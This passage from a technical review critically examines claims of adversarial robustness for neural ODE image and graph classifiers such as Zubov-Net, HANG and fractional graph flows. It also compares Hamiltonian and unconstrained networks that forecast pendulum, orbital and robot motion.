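Chu and colleagues attacked the model with PGD and an iterated version of FGSM. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 50.9 per cent with a budget of 2/255 and 49.1 per cent at 8/255. Without the projection, the same network's accuracy fell from 42.7 to 27.3 per cent between those budgets. The model's insensitivity to the budget more likely comes from a fault in the test, although Chu and colleagues present it as a strength. The smallest budget lowered accuracy by 37 points, and quadrupling it lowered accuracy by less than two more. After adversarial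 training, the accuracy was 78.0 per cent at 2/255 and 77.7 per cent at 8/255. By comparison, the TRADES network in the SODEF experiments had 53.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Chu and colleagues ran no gradient-free or transferred attacks, which could have revealed gradient masking, and they report no certified accuracy.

### Fitting the basins to the classes

Luo and colleagues try to learn the basins and the decision regions together. Their model, Zubov-Net, has no separate final layer. It learns one function $V_i$ for each class, with its minimum at that class's equilibrium, and converts it to

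$$W_i=1-e^{-V_i},$$

which is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 as $V_i$ grows. The predicted class is the one with the smallest $W_i$ at the final state.

The link to the flow comes from a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. Under some conditions on $W$, the basin of an equilibrium is exactly the set where $W<1$ if

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\Phi\,(1-W)$$

along trajectories, where $\Phi$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Luo and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the two sides. Another penalty pushes the regions of different classes apart, and a classification loss steers each training image into its own region. All of these are soft constraints.

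If the mismatch in Zubov's equation is exactly zero, the paper proves that the regions match the true basins and do not overlap. It also derives a certified radius,

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{1-W_y(z)}{L_\phi L_W},$$

where $z$ is the starting state, $y$ the correct class, and $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of $W_y$. But the mismatch can't be zero in this architecture. Each $V_i$ is finite at every state, so every $W_i$ is below 1 everywhere and the region of each class is the whole space. Regions that each fill the whole space overlap, which contradicts the paper's own result for a zero mismatch. In training, the measured mismatch levelled off at about 0.03. The radius therefore certifies nothing for the trained model, and the paper gives no certified accuracies.

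Luo and colleagues ran a wider range of attacks than Chu and colleagues did. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, with attack budgets measured in the maximum norm. The projected neural ODE uses the same kind of projection that Chu and colleagues used.

| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 39.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 | not reported | not reported |
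| Projected neural ODE | 45.1 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 16.9 | 3.3 |
| LyaNet | 49.3 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 16.2 | 4.3 |
| Zubov-Net | 56.8 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 24.9 | 6.8 |

The PGD results can't be accurate measures of robustness. The undefended residual network kept more accuracy under ten steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM, and doubling the budget made almost no difference. Square lowered Zubov-Net's accuracy by 34 points more than PGD did at the same budget, although Square uses no gradients. Adversarial images made on other networks also lowered Zubov-Net's accuracy far more than PGD did, to 23.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues cite these black-box results as further evidence of robustness and don't discuss what they imply about the white-box ones.

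A loose solver probably does not explain this result. When the group varied the solver, the measured robustness was slightly higher with an accurate solver than with Euler steps, whereas Carrara and colleagues found that robustness increased when they loosened the tolerance.

Zubov-Net still beat the other two stable designs under every attack in the table, so fitting the basins to the classes may help a little. An experiment without the separation penalty suggests that stronger attraction does not help. Luo and colleagues replaced Zubov's equation with an inequality that lets $W$ fall faster. The average rate of fall doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, but mean accuracy over ten kinds of noise and attack dropped from 65.7 to 64.3 per cent. This is weak evidence, because half of those tests were attacks with the weaknesses just described.

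They also trained Zubov-Net with TRADES. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 16/255, the combination reached 25.8 per cent accuracy, against 25.1 per cent for the best of three other adversarially trained networks. They don't report the spread between training runs, so the 0.7-point difference could be due to chance. Adversarial training raised Zubov-Net's accuracy under this attack by 19 points.

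## Did energy conservation make graph networks harder to attack?

Zhao and colleagues used their example with two decay rates to argue that stability alone doesn't protect a classifier. They proposed conserving energy instead, and tested this on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Their model, HANG (from "Hamiltonian graph diffusion"), kept far more of its accuracy under several attacks than other graph networks did. It is much harder to show that conserving energy caused those gains.

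### Attacks on a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In Cora, a standard test set, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the 5,429 edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 numbers, called its features, and belongs to one of seven classes. Node classification means predicting each node's class. A graph neural network does this by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, which helps because papers that cite each other often belong to the same class. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the simplest common design.

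In a graph neural flow, a differential equation does the combining:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=F(W,X),$$

where $X$ holds the features of all the nodes and $W$ describes the edges. GRAND, a flow modelled on the spread of heat, uses $dX/dt=(A(X)-I)X$. The matrix $A(X)$ contains learned weights for the neighbours, so each node moves toward a weighted average of the nodes around it. GraphBel uses a related kind of diffusion that its designers chose to withstand changes to the edges. GraphCON treats the nodes as coupled oscillators,

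$$\frac{dX}{dt}=Y,\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=\sigma(F(X))-\gamma X-\alpha Y,$$

where $\gamma$ acts like a spring and $\alpha$ like friction.

A modification attack adds or removes edges and sometimes changes features. An injection attack leaves the existing nodes and edges alone and adds new nodes, whose features and connections the attacker chooses, much as a spammer creates fake accounts. Zhao and colleagues injected nodes after training (evasion) but made their modification attacks before training (poisoning).

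Both kinds of attack change the vector field, because $W$ is part of it. If the attacker replaces $W$ with $\tilde W$, the gap $v$ between the attacked and the original features obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt}\approx DF\,v+\big[F(\tilde W,X)-F(W,X)\big].$$

The bracket drives the trajectories apart even if they start at the same point, so a bound on how much the flow amplifies a change in the starting state doesn't cover these attacks. Poisoning also changes the weights, because the model is trained on the altered graph.

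### A learned energy for the whole graph

HANG compresses each node's features to a shorter list, for example of 64 numbers, which it uses as the node's position $q$. In the implementation, the momentum $p$ starts as a copy of $q$. The energy is

$$H(q,p)=\big\|g_2\big(\tanh(g_1(q,p))\big)\big\|_2,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are graph convolutions with trainable weights. The norm runs over all the nodes, so the whole graph has a single energy. Hamilton's equations then move every node's position and momentum until time 3. The final layer predicts the classes from $q$ and discards $p$.

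The exact flow conserves this energy, but the system need not have a stable equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues designed a second version, HANG-quad, to add Lyapunov stability. Its energy is $H=T(q,p)+U(q)$, where the kinetic part $T$ is quadratic in the momentum $p$ and positive whenever $p$ isn't zero. By the Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem, a resting state of such a system is Lyapunov stable if it lies at a strict local minimum of $U$, like a ball at the bottom of a frictionless valley.

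If $U$ had only one minimum, all the classes would share one resting state. HANG-quad therefore applies a sine to the output of a graph attention layer (a layer that learns how much weight each neighbour gets) and takes the norm, which can give $U$ many minima. This does not guarantee that $U$ has strict minima near the data after training, and flat directions in $U$ would break the theorem's condition.

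### Injected nodes

Zhao and colleagues used several injection attacks. The PGD attack attaches new nodes at random and optimises their features by projected gradient descent. TDGIA searches for weak points in the graph's connections before attaching nodes, and MetaGIA refines edges and features in turn. On Cora, the standard budget was 60 new nodes with an edge limit of 20. The table gives accuracies on Cora in per cent.

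| Model | Clean | PGD, black-box | TDGIA, black-box | PGD, white-box | TDGIA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 67.7 | 64.5 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| GraphCON | 86.3 | 42.8 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 19.0 |
| GraphBel | 86.1 | 40.0 | 39.1 | 37.2 | 15.5 |
| GRAND | 87.5 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 36.0 | 14.7 |
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 35.8 | 33.1 |

HANG-quad's clean accuracy is about 7 points lower than HANG's on Cora, but less than 2 points lower on Pubmed, a larger citation network. Under the white-box TDGIA attack on Pubmed, accuracy was 69.6 per cent for HANG, 87.9 for HANG-quad and 36.2 for GRAND.

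The GCN's black-box and white-box results are identical to the last digit, including the spread between runs, on all four datasets that appear in both tests, so the substitute model for the black-box attacks was probably a GCN. If so, the black-box columns partly measure how much a model differs from a GCN, and the white-box columns are better evidence. HANG loses 23 points under white-box TDGIA but still scores 45 points higher than GraphCON.

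The comparison also depends on how carefully the other models were tuned. In *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran black-box PGD on Cora with the same budget and measured 63.9 per cent accuracy for GraphBel, not 40.0. Their GraphBel had a lower clean accuracy of 79.1 per cent, close to HANG-quad's. Most of these researchers had also worked on HANG, so a change of settings seems a likelier cause than different testing practices. HANG and HANG-quad are still more accurate under attack, but by about 15 points instead of nearly 40.

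GraphBel came closest to HANG on a network of products that Amazon customers bought together. When Zhao and colleagues targeted chosen nodes in this network with three black-box injection attacks, GraphBel kept 88 to 89 per cent accuracy, compared with about 91 per cent for HANG and 66 to 82 per cent for GRAND. So a diffusion model can nearly match HANG without a Hamiltonian.

### When the attacker has a larger budget

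HANG-quad's advantage over HANG disappears when the attacker can inject more nodes. Under black-box MetaGIA on Cora, HANG-quad's accuracy was 76.0 per cent with 100 injected nodes but 18.2 per cent with 120. HANG's accuracy was 73.6 per cent with 120 nodes and 68.4 per cent with 200. Under PGD with 200 nodes, HANG's accuracy was 66.0 per cent and HANG-quad's was 29.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding Lyapunov stability helps only against small perturbations of the graph.

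HANG-quad's accuracy then rose again to 59.5 per cent with 140 injected nodes, before falling to 17.8 per cent with 160. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the attack with 140 nodes must have missed perturbations that the attack with 120 had found. The attacks at smaller budgets may also have missed stronger perturbations.

The white-box results for HANG-quad raise a similar doubt. On Citeseer, another citation network, it scored 71.9 per cent on the clean graph, 71.1 under black-box PGD and 72.2 under white-box PGD. These differences are within the spread between runs, so the attacker gained no measurable advantage from computing the model's own gradients. Either gradient masking or real robustness at that budget would explain this. The published results don't show which explanation is right, because the larger-budget tests were all black-box and Zhao and colleagues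 ran no gradient-free attack.

### Altered edges

To test modification attacks, Zhao and colleagues used graphs that Metattack had already altered. Metattack treats the edges as adjustable settings of the training process and searches for the changes that leave the trained model least accurate. The table shows percentage accuracy on Polblogs, a network of political blogs. Pro-GNN is a defence that tries to repair the graph during training.

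| Edges altered | HANG | HANG-quad | GraphCON | GRAND | GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 93.2 |
| 5% | 80.2 | 94.4 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 73.1 | 93.3 |
| 15% | 71.7 | 90.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| 25% | 65.8 | 86.9 | 58.7 | 67.7 | 49.2 | 63.2 |

GRAND, which only diffuses, did slightly better than HANG at four of the five attack strengths. HANG-quad did far better than both, although its accuracy at the 25 per cent attack strength varied by about 9 points between runs. HANG and HANG-quad both have Hamiltonian form, so energy conservation can't explain the 21-point gap between them.

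On Pubmed, the same attack hardly affected any of the graph flows. With a quarter of the edges altered, GraphCON had 86.0 per cent accuracy, HANG 85.1 and GRAND 83.7, while the GCN had dropped from 87.2 to 75.5. Under Nettack, which targets individually chosen nodes, HANG led GRAND by only 2 points on Cora but by 24 on Citeseer after five changes per node.

The edge changes in these attacks all came from ready-made graphs or from other models, and nobody who designed them had access to HANG. HANG's accuracy could be much lower against an attacker with that access.

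### The argument for conservation

There is good reason to expect a Hamiltonian flow to resist attack better than diffusion does. Diffusion pulls each node toward its neighbours, so the differences between nodes decay exponentially, and an injected neighbour enters the average as the node's own distinguishing features fade. A Hamiltonian flow can't shrink differences in every direction, because the singular values of its Jacobian come in reciprocal pairs. If it amplifies perturbations only a little, it also shrinks the differences between classes only a little. Zhao and colleagues plot the feature energies of two nodes from different classes. The energies move together in GRAND, a diffusion model, and stay apart in HANG, a Hamiltonian one.

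Their second argument is based on the energy of the whole graph. They reason that an attack usually changes a small region, while the energy ties all the nodes together. To mislead the classifier, the attacker would have to steer some nodes onto new trajectories while keeping the total energy constant. They think this would be very hard to do without causing visible inconsistencies elsewhere.

But the attacker doesn't have to keep anything constant. Hamilton's equations conserve the energy of whatever graph the model receives, and an altered graph has its own energy function. Take a node with energy $(q^2+p^2)/2$ that starts at rest at $q=0$, where it would stay forever. The attacker connects it, through a spring of stiffness 1, to a new node at position 10 that is too heavy to move. This adds $(q-10)^2/2$ to the energy. The original node now follows

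$$q(t)=5\big(1-\cos(\sqrt2\,t)\big),$$

and reaches $q=10$ by time 2.2. The total energy is exactly 50 throughout.

A constant total energy doesn't protect individual nodes either. Zhao and colleagues write that their model preserves the energy of each node's features, but nodes can exchange energy while the total stays constant, as two pendulums joined by a weak spring do. With 64 positions and 64 momenta per node, the state for Cora has 346,624 coordinates, and conserving the total energy imposes only one constraint on them.

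### Discarding the momentum

The argument about preserved differences is stronger, but it applies to position and momentum together, and HANG's final layer reads only the position. Suppose the learned energy were that of a simple spring, $(q^2+p^2)/2$. HANG starts with $p=q=x$ and, in the main experiments, takes three Euler steps of size 1. Each step adds the momentum to the position and subtracts the old position from the momentum:

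$$(x,\,x)\;\to\;(2x,\,0)\;\to\;(2x,\,-2x)\;\to\;(0,\,-4x).$$

The final position is zero for every input, so all the information about the node is in the momentum, which the model discards. The exact solution also has zero position for every input at time 2.36, while conserving energy perfectly.

A trained network would avoid such an energy because it couldn't use it to classify anything. In that case, training keeps the classes apart in $q$, and the Hamiltonian form doesn't guarantee it. Discarding the momentum $p$ could also help the defence, if the effect of an attack ends up in $p$. Measuring how far an attack moves $q$ and $p$ separately would show whether this happens in HANG, but Zhao and colleagues report only accuracies.

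### Was the energy conserved at all?

Forward Euler also adds energy to the spring at every step. HANG's learned energy function may curve much less than the spring's, so its energy could drift only slightly, but the computation doesn't guarantee that.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the black-box injection attacks on Citeseer with other solvers. The table gives HANG's accuracy in per cent.

| Solver | Clean | PGD | TDGIA | MetaGIA |
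|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 74.1 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| RK4 | 73.7 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| Symplectic Euler | 71.4 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Dormand–Prince (adaptive) | 75.2 | 73.6 | 72.1 | 71.8 |

HANG's accuracy barely differs between solvers, so its robustness evidently doesn't depend on Euler's method, which counts in its favour. But these solvers generally differ greatly in how well they conserve energy. If conservation made HANG robust, one would expect it to resist attack better with solvers that conserve energy better, unless energy drift was negligible with all of them. The paper doesn't report the energy error under attack, which would settle the point.

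It also describes symplectic (semi-implicit) Euler as inherently energy-conserving, but the method conserves energy only approximately. When the energy mixes $q$ and $p$, as HANG's does, the method is symplectic only if the solver solves an implicit equation for each new momentum.

GraphCON offers another comparison. Without friction or an activation function, and with a fixed symmetric matrix $A$ in place of the learned coupling, it conserves

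$$H=\tfrac12\|Y\|^2+\tfrac12X^\top(\gamma I-A)X$$

for each feature. GraphCON nevertheless fell to 19.0 per cent under white-box TDGIA. This counts only weakly against conservation, because a GraphCON with an activation function or friction needn't conserve anything. Training one under the conserving conditions and attacking it would be a fairer test.

GraphCON is a special case of HANG if $H$ is given by the formula above, which includes the kinetic energy. Zhao and colleagues instead justify the connection by saying that $H$ could be the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes' features. That energy depends only on $q$, so $dq/dt=\partial H/\partial p$ would be zero and the features would never change.

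### A limit on each neighbour's influence

HANG also differs from its competitors in a way unrelated to conservation. Its energy function uses tanh, which never exceeds 1 in size, so the energy of a given graph has a fixed maximum. This invalidates Zhao and colleagues' argument that the state must stay bounded because an unbounded state would need unbounded energy. For example, a single node with $H=|\tanh p|$ and a starting momentum of $p=0.5$ would keep the same momentum and energy while its position moved at a speed of 0.79 forever.

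The saturation may still be useful as a defence because it limits how fast any node can move, however extreme an injected neighbour's features are. Very large features could even push tanh into its flat part, where its slope, and therefore the neighbour's influence, is close to zero. In GRAND, by contrast, a neighbour with features ten times as large contributes ten times as much to a node's movement, for given attention weights.

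This is a hypothesis, but HANG-quad's failure at large budgets is consistent with it. HANG-quad's kinetic energy is quadratic in the momentum, so its velocities have no such limit. The attacker also sets the starting momentum of every injected node through that node's features. One could test the hypothesis by keeping HANG's energy network and replacing the Hamiltonian motion with a downhill flow, $-\nabla H$. The velocities would have the same limit, but the energy would fall instead of staying constant. If that model were just as robust, the Hamiltonian form would be unnecessary. The published ablations change the solver but not the vector field, so they don't test this.

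HANG does use the graph when it classifies nodes. White-box TDGIA lowered its accuracy on Cora by 23 points, and the injected nodes could only have done that through their edges. They would have had no effect on a classifier that used only each node's own features.

### Fractional-order flows

Kang and colleagues made graph flows more robust without conserving energy. They kept the right-hand sides of GRAND, GraphBel and GraphCON and replaced the time derivative with a fractional one of order $\beta$, between 0 and 1:

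$$D_t^\beta X(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(1-\beta)}\int_0^t\frac{X'(\tau)}{(t-\tau)^{\beta}}\,d\tau .$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The integral covers the whole past of the trajectory, so the model depends on its earlier states as well as its current one. When $\beta=1$, the formula reduces to the ordinary derivative.

The effect is easiest to see in the solver. For $\beta=0.5$ and steps of size 1, the state after three steps is approximately

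$$X_3=X_0+0.36\,F_0+0.47\,F_1+1.13\,F_2,$$

where $F_j$ is the right-hand side at step $j$. In Euler's method all three weights would be 1. The influence of early mixing between neighbours fades, while the node's original features $X_0$ keep their full weight.

The paper's theory concerns an upper bound on the effect of a perturbation. In the ordinary case this is the familiar $e^{LT}$, with $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the vector field. In the fractional case it becomes

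$$E_\beta(LT^\beta),\qquad E_\beta(z)=\sum_{j=0}^\infty\frac{z^j}{\Gamma(j\beta+1)},$$

up to a constant. Kang and colleagues prove that the bound gets smaller as $\beta$ decreases, provided that $L<1$ and $T$ is large enough. With $L=0.5$ and $T=10$, it falls from 148 at $\beta=1$ to 24 at $\beta=0.5$. With $L=2$ the order reverses, and the bound rises from about $5\times10^8$ to $5\times10^{17}$.

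The condition $L<1$ is hard for diffusion to meet. If GRAND's matrix $A$ is fixed and symmetric, with rows that sum to 1 and no connection from a node to itself, then its diagonal is zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. One eigenvalue is 1, so another must be negative, and $A-I$ therefore has a norm above 1. The bound is also very loose here, because this diffusion never enlarges a change to the features.

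The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem because they compare each model with its fractional version. The table shows accuracy in per cent under black-box PGD injection.

| Model | Cora, ordinary | Cora, fractional | Citeseer, ordinary | Citeseer, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 36.8 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| GraphBel | 63.9 | 69.5 | 47.7 | 60.8 |
| GraphCON | 48.4 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 54.5 |

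The fractional versions add no trainable parameters, but $\beta$ must be chosen. In a separate test, accuracy under all three injection attacks fell as $\beta$ rose. Under white-box PGD on the Amazon network, GraphCON was 13.1 per cent accurate and its fractional version 71.6 per cent. Kang and colleagues didn't include HANG in these comparisons. HANG's 78.4 per cent on Cora is higher than any figure in the table, but such results can vary widely between papers, as the two GraphBel results show.

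A plausible reason for the gain is that differences between nodes decay more slowly under the fractional flow. Under ordinary diffusion, a difference that decays at rate 1 falls to 0.005 per cent of its original size by time 10. With $\beta=0.5$, about 17 per cent remains. The better argument for HANG is also that a node's own information survives the mixing, but the fractional flow achieves this without a Hamiltonian.

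### Making the edges part of the state

Eliasof, Murari and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*, chose contraction instead of conservation. Their model evolves the features $X$ and the table of edges $A$ together:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=f(t,X,A),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}=g(t,A).$$

An altered edge is now a change in the starting state, so a bound on how much such changes grow can cover it. The method measures a change to $A$ by the sum of absolute differences, which is the number of altered entries when every entry is zero or one. The equation for $A$ is designed to contract in that measure. The paper reports accuracy equal to or better than that of earlier defences on several benchmarks. However, its tests use poisoning, which changes the trained weights, and a contraction bound for fixed weights does not cover that change.

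Eliasof and colleagues also tested their model on altered graphs from *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), which tailored attacks to each of seven graph defences. All seven were less robust than their designers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN. One, which filters the table of edges, dropped to 24 and 9 per cent accuracy in two of the tests. The altered graphs are available as a basic check for new defences, but Zhao and colleagues didn't run HANG on them. Their white-box injection attacks come closest because they use HANG's own gradients, but these are standard methods that weren't designed to exploit its saturating energy or discarded momentum.

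### Adding adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues also trained HANG and a graph attention network (GAT), which is not a neural ODE, on PGD examples. The table gives accuracies in per cent on Pubmed under white-box injection attacks.

| Model | Clean | PGD | TDGIA | MetaGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 87.4 | 38.0 | 24.4 | 40.0 |
| GAT, adversarially trained | 85.9 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 44.4 |
| HANG | 89.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 84.6 |
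| HANG, adversarially trained | 89.4 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

Against PGD and TDGIA, the adversarially trained GAT beat HANG without such training by more than 12 points. But the GAT still had almost no defence against MetaGIA, which wasn't used in its training, while the adversarially trained HANG lost less than one point under any of the three attacks. HANG's design and adversarial training thus seem to work well together. HANG is slower than GRAND, though, taking 17 milliseconds rather than 2 to classify the Cora graph, mainly because it has to differentiate its energy before every step.

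## Do Hamiltonian models predict physical motion more reliably from perturbed starting states?

The energy that HANG learns does not describe a physical object, so there is no particular reason why conserving it should help. A Hamiltonian network is most likely to help with systems that have a real energy, such as a pendulum or a planet. On average, Hamiltonian networks forecast motion more accurately than unconstrained ones if the real system conserves energy and there is enough training data. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from conserving energy, and nobody seems to have compared Hamiltonian and unconstrained models under worst-case perturbations.

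A test can add random noise to the starting state, search for the worst-case perturbation within a budget, or use a starting state that was not in the training data but usually comes from the same range. Most published tests use the third method.

### The same data, solver and size

Kemunto and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison, between a Hamiltonian network and a baseline that outputs the velocity directly. The networks were almost equal in size and used the same solver and optimiser settings. Both learned from the same 70 pendulum trajectories, with the same velocities estimated from neighbouring points. The test used 15 other trajectories, with starting positions and momenta from the same range of −1 to 1.

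The table gives averages over five training runs. The state errors are the square roots of the published mean squared errors. Time 100 is about 16 swings.

| Time | State error, baseline | State error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, baseline | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0038 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | 0.0002 |
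| 50 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.0046 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.0091 | 0.0002 |

At time 10, the length of the training trajectories, the Hamiltonian model and the baseline have practically equal state errors. By time 100, the baseline's error is four times the Hamiltonian model's. The published ratio of 15.8 is for squared errors. It is imprecise because the baseline's squared error varied between training runs by more than its average.

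Between times 10 and 100, the Hamiltonian network's state error grew about tenfold, in proportion to time. A model that stays on nearly the right orbit but runs slightly fast or slow would behave like this. The baseline's error grew 35-fold. Its energy drifts, and a pendulum's period depends on its energy, so the baseline's timing gets steadily worse.

The size of the Hamiltonian network's energy error is also consistent with how closely the network learned the true energy. Kemunto and colleagues compared the learned and true energies on a grid of states and found that they differed by at most 0.0002, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the motion. This limits the energy error to twice that amount, 0.0004, while the predicted motion stays in the region the grid covers.

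The Hamiltonian network outperformed the baseline only when it had enough training data. With 8 training trajectories, its mean squared error in the velocity was twice the baseline's, but with 16 it was a third of the baseline's. The baseline's error was 5.3 times the Hamiltonian network's with 32 trajectories and 2.7 times with 64, when both networks were very accurate.

### Planetary orbits

The same group then ran tests on the Kepler problem, in which two bodies attract each other by gravity. The state has three position and three momentum coordinates. The researchers generated 60 trajectories of length 6, with starting speeds within 25 per cent of the speed for a circular orbit, and set some aside for testing.

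At time 10, after less than two orbits, the Hamiltonian network's state error was 0.78 and the baseline's was 1.81. The orbits started at radii between 0.9 and 1.4, so even the better model predicted the planet's motion poorly. The Hamiltonian network's energy error was 0.042, compared with 0.33 for the baseline. For comparison, a circular orbit in the middle of the tested range has an energy of −0.43. The Hamiltonian network's energy error also kept growing up to time 10, whereas it levelled off for the pendulum.

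The Hamiltonian network's lead was largest at time 1, when its squared state error was 27 times smaller than the other network's. That factor fell to 2.5 at time 2 and was 5.5 at time 10. The Hamiltonian network also kept angular momentum four times closer to its true value, although neither network's design guarantees that angular momentum stays constant.

### Which assumption does the work?

A Hamiltonian network differs from a plain neural ODE in several ways. Gruver and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences, using pendulums with several links and pendulums made of springs. They tested forecasts 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

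Gruver and colleagues first looked at energy conservation and concluded that it could not explain the Hamiltonian networks' better forecasts. A model's energy error depended mainly on how accurate its forecast was. A neural ODE and a Hamiltonian network with similar state errors had similar energy errors.

The pendulum results of Kemunto and colleagues don't fit this pattern. At time 10, their two networks had almost the same state error, but the Hamiltonian network's energy error was 4.6 times smaller. The results may differ because the earlier study used more complicated systems, or because a difference of this size is hard to see in a plot that pools several systems and training runs.

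Gruver and colleagues next tested the Hamiltonian form itself. A vector field $F$ defined on the whole state space has Hamiltonian form exactly when the matrix $J\,DF$ is symmetric, where $DF$ is the Jacobian of $F$. They therefore trained ordinary neural ODEs with the penalty

$$\big\|(J\,DF)^\top-J\,DF\big\|^2 .$$

The penalty hardly improved the forecasts, even at its best strength. For the larger systems, models closer to Hamiltonian form tended to forecast worse. A hard constraint might help more than a soft one like this penalty, but even the models that violated the constraint very little did not forecast consistently better.

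What helped most was a simpler assumption. In mechanics, the rate of change of position is the velocity, which is already part of the state. A second-order neural ODE builds this in and learns only the acceleration:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=A_\theta(q,v).$$

Half of the vector field is then exact. Many Hamiltonian networks make the same assumption implicitly, because they split the energy into a kinetic part that depends on momentum in a fixed way and a potential part that depends only on position. When Gruver and colleagues gave this structure to plain neural ODEs, most of the gap between them and Hamiltonian networks disappeared.

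A gap remained for systems described by angles, such as a chain of rigid links. The energy of such a chain has a fairly short formula, but its derivatives have many more terms, so a network can learn the energy more easily than the acceleration. For spring pendulums in ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates, where energy and acceleration are about equally complicated, the second-order neural ODE was as good or slightly better. The plain neural ODE did best on a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, which the group attributed to difficulty training the other models.

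In Kemunto and colleagues' pendulum experiment, learning an energy helped by itself, at least over long times. Their Hamiltonian network learned one general function of position and momentum, without a separate kinetic part, and their baseline learned both velocities, so second-order structure can't explain the Hamiltonian network's lead. A second-order baseline might still have matched that network, but they did not include one.

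### A body that nobody observes

In *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations*, Meltzer, Eidnes and Stasik (2026) found a case in which second-order structure was not enough. Three masses move in a plane, joined in a triangle by springs whose force grows with the cube of the extension. The training loss compares the model with the data for only two of the masses. The model receives the third mass's starting state but not its later motion.

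They trained four models ten times each and tested them from new random starting states. One Hamiltonian model learned the total energy, and another learned only the potential energy, with the masses and the kinetic energy taken as known. The other two were a plain neural ODE and a second-order one. All four received the distances between the masses instead of their absolute positions. The table gives median squared errors.

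| Model | Hidden mass, training length | Observed masses, 20 times longer | Hidden mass, 20 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian, potential only | $8\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Hamiltonian, total energy | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Plain neural ODE | 0.039 | 13.8 | 474 |
| Second-order neural ODE | 0.098 | 104 | 460,000 |

Over the training length, all four models had squared errors below one millionth for the observed masses, so nobody could have predicted from the data alone that the second-order neural ODE would do worst afterward.

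The likely reason is that a neural ODE has separate outputs for the force on each mass, and training corrects the hidden mass's outputs only through their later effect on the other two. A Hamiltonian model derives all the forces from one energy. If that energy depends only on distances, a spring between an observed mass and the hidden one must pull both equally hard in opposite directions, so the observed masses provide information about the force on the hidden one.

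This explanation depends more on equal and opposite forces than on conserved energy. Meltzer and colleagues can't separate their effects, because both of their Hamiltonian models conserve energy and total momentum. The comparison would need a neural ODE with equal and opposite forces but no energy function.

### Friction and driving forces

When Gruver and colleagues added drag to their pendulums, Hamiltonian networks without a drag term fitted the data poorly. A version with extra terms for damping and control did well, but the second-order neural ODE nearly matched it with a fraction of the parameters. The second-order model's equation, $dv/dt=A_\theta(q,v)$, can already represent drag.

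They also tested simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which limbs hit the ground and motors add energy. They trained the models on 40,000 trajectory fragments, each three time steps long, and tested them on trajectories of 200 steps. The Hamiltonian networks had trouble fitting even the training data, and they did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot. The second-order neural ODEs did much better than both.

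Brantner and Tyranowski (2026) had more success combining Hamiltonian structure with friction, though on simpler systems, in *Learning deterministic and stochastic forced Hamiltonian systems*. Their network predicts the state one time step ahead through a chain of small steps, each with its own learned kinetic energy, potential energy and outside force. The baseline is a residual network of the same size rather than a neural ODE, so the comparison also differs in how the models treat time.

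For a damped spring, the two networks had only 74 and 72 parameters. The researchers trained them from 400 starting states and tested them from 49 others at six levels of friction. The structured network had the lower average error at every level. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, both networks followed the true motion well in the published example, but with 0.001 the residual network was clearly worse. Strong friction brings the mass to rest quickly and shrinks errors along with the motion, whereas weak friction gives errors time to build up.

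The averaged results also varied somewhat by starting state. With a coefficient of 0.005, the structured network was better from $(-0.75,-0.75)$, but the residual network was slightly better from $(0.25,0.25)$.

In a further test, a periodic force drove the spring. The residual network needed 4,761 starting states to reach accuracy similar to what the structured network achieved with 625, or 7.6 times as many. With very little data, however, Kemunto and colleagues found that the Hamiltonian network did worse, so structure does not always reduce the amount of data needed.

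### Keeping the state within bounds

A model can conserve its learned energy perfectly and still predict a state that diverges to infinity if that energy doesn't rise in every direction. Two groups have tested models constrained so that it does.

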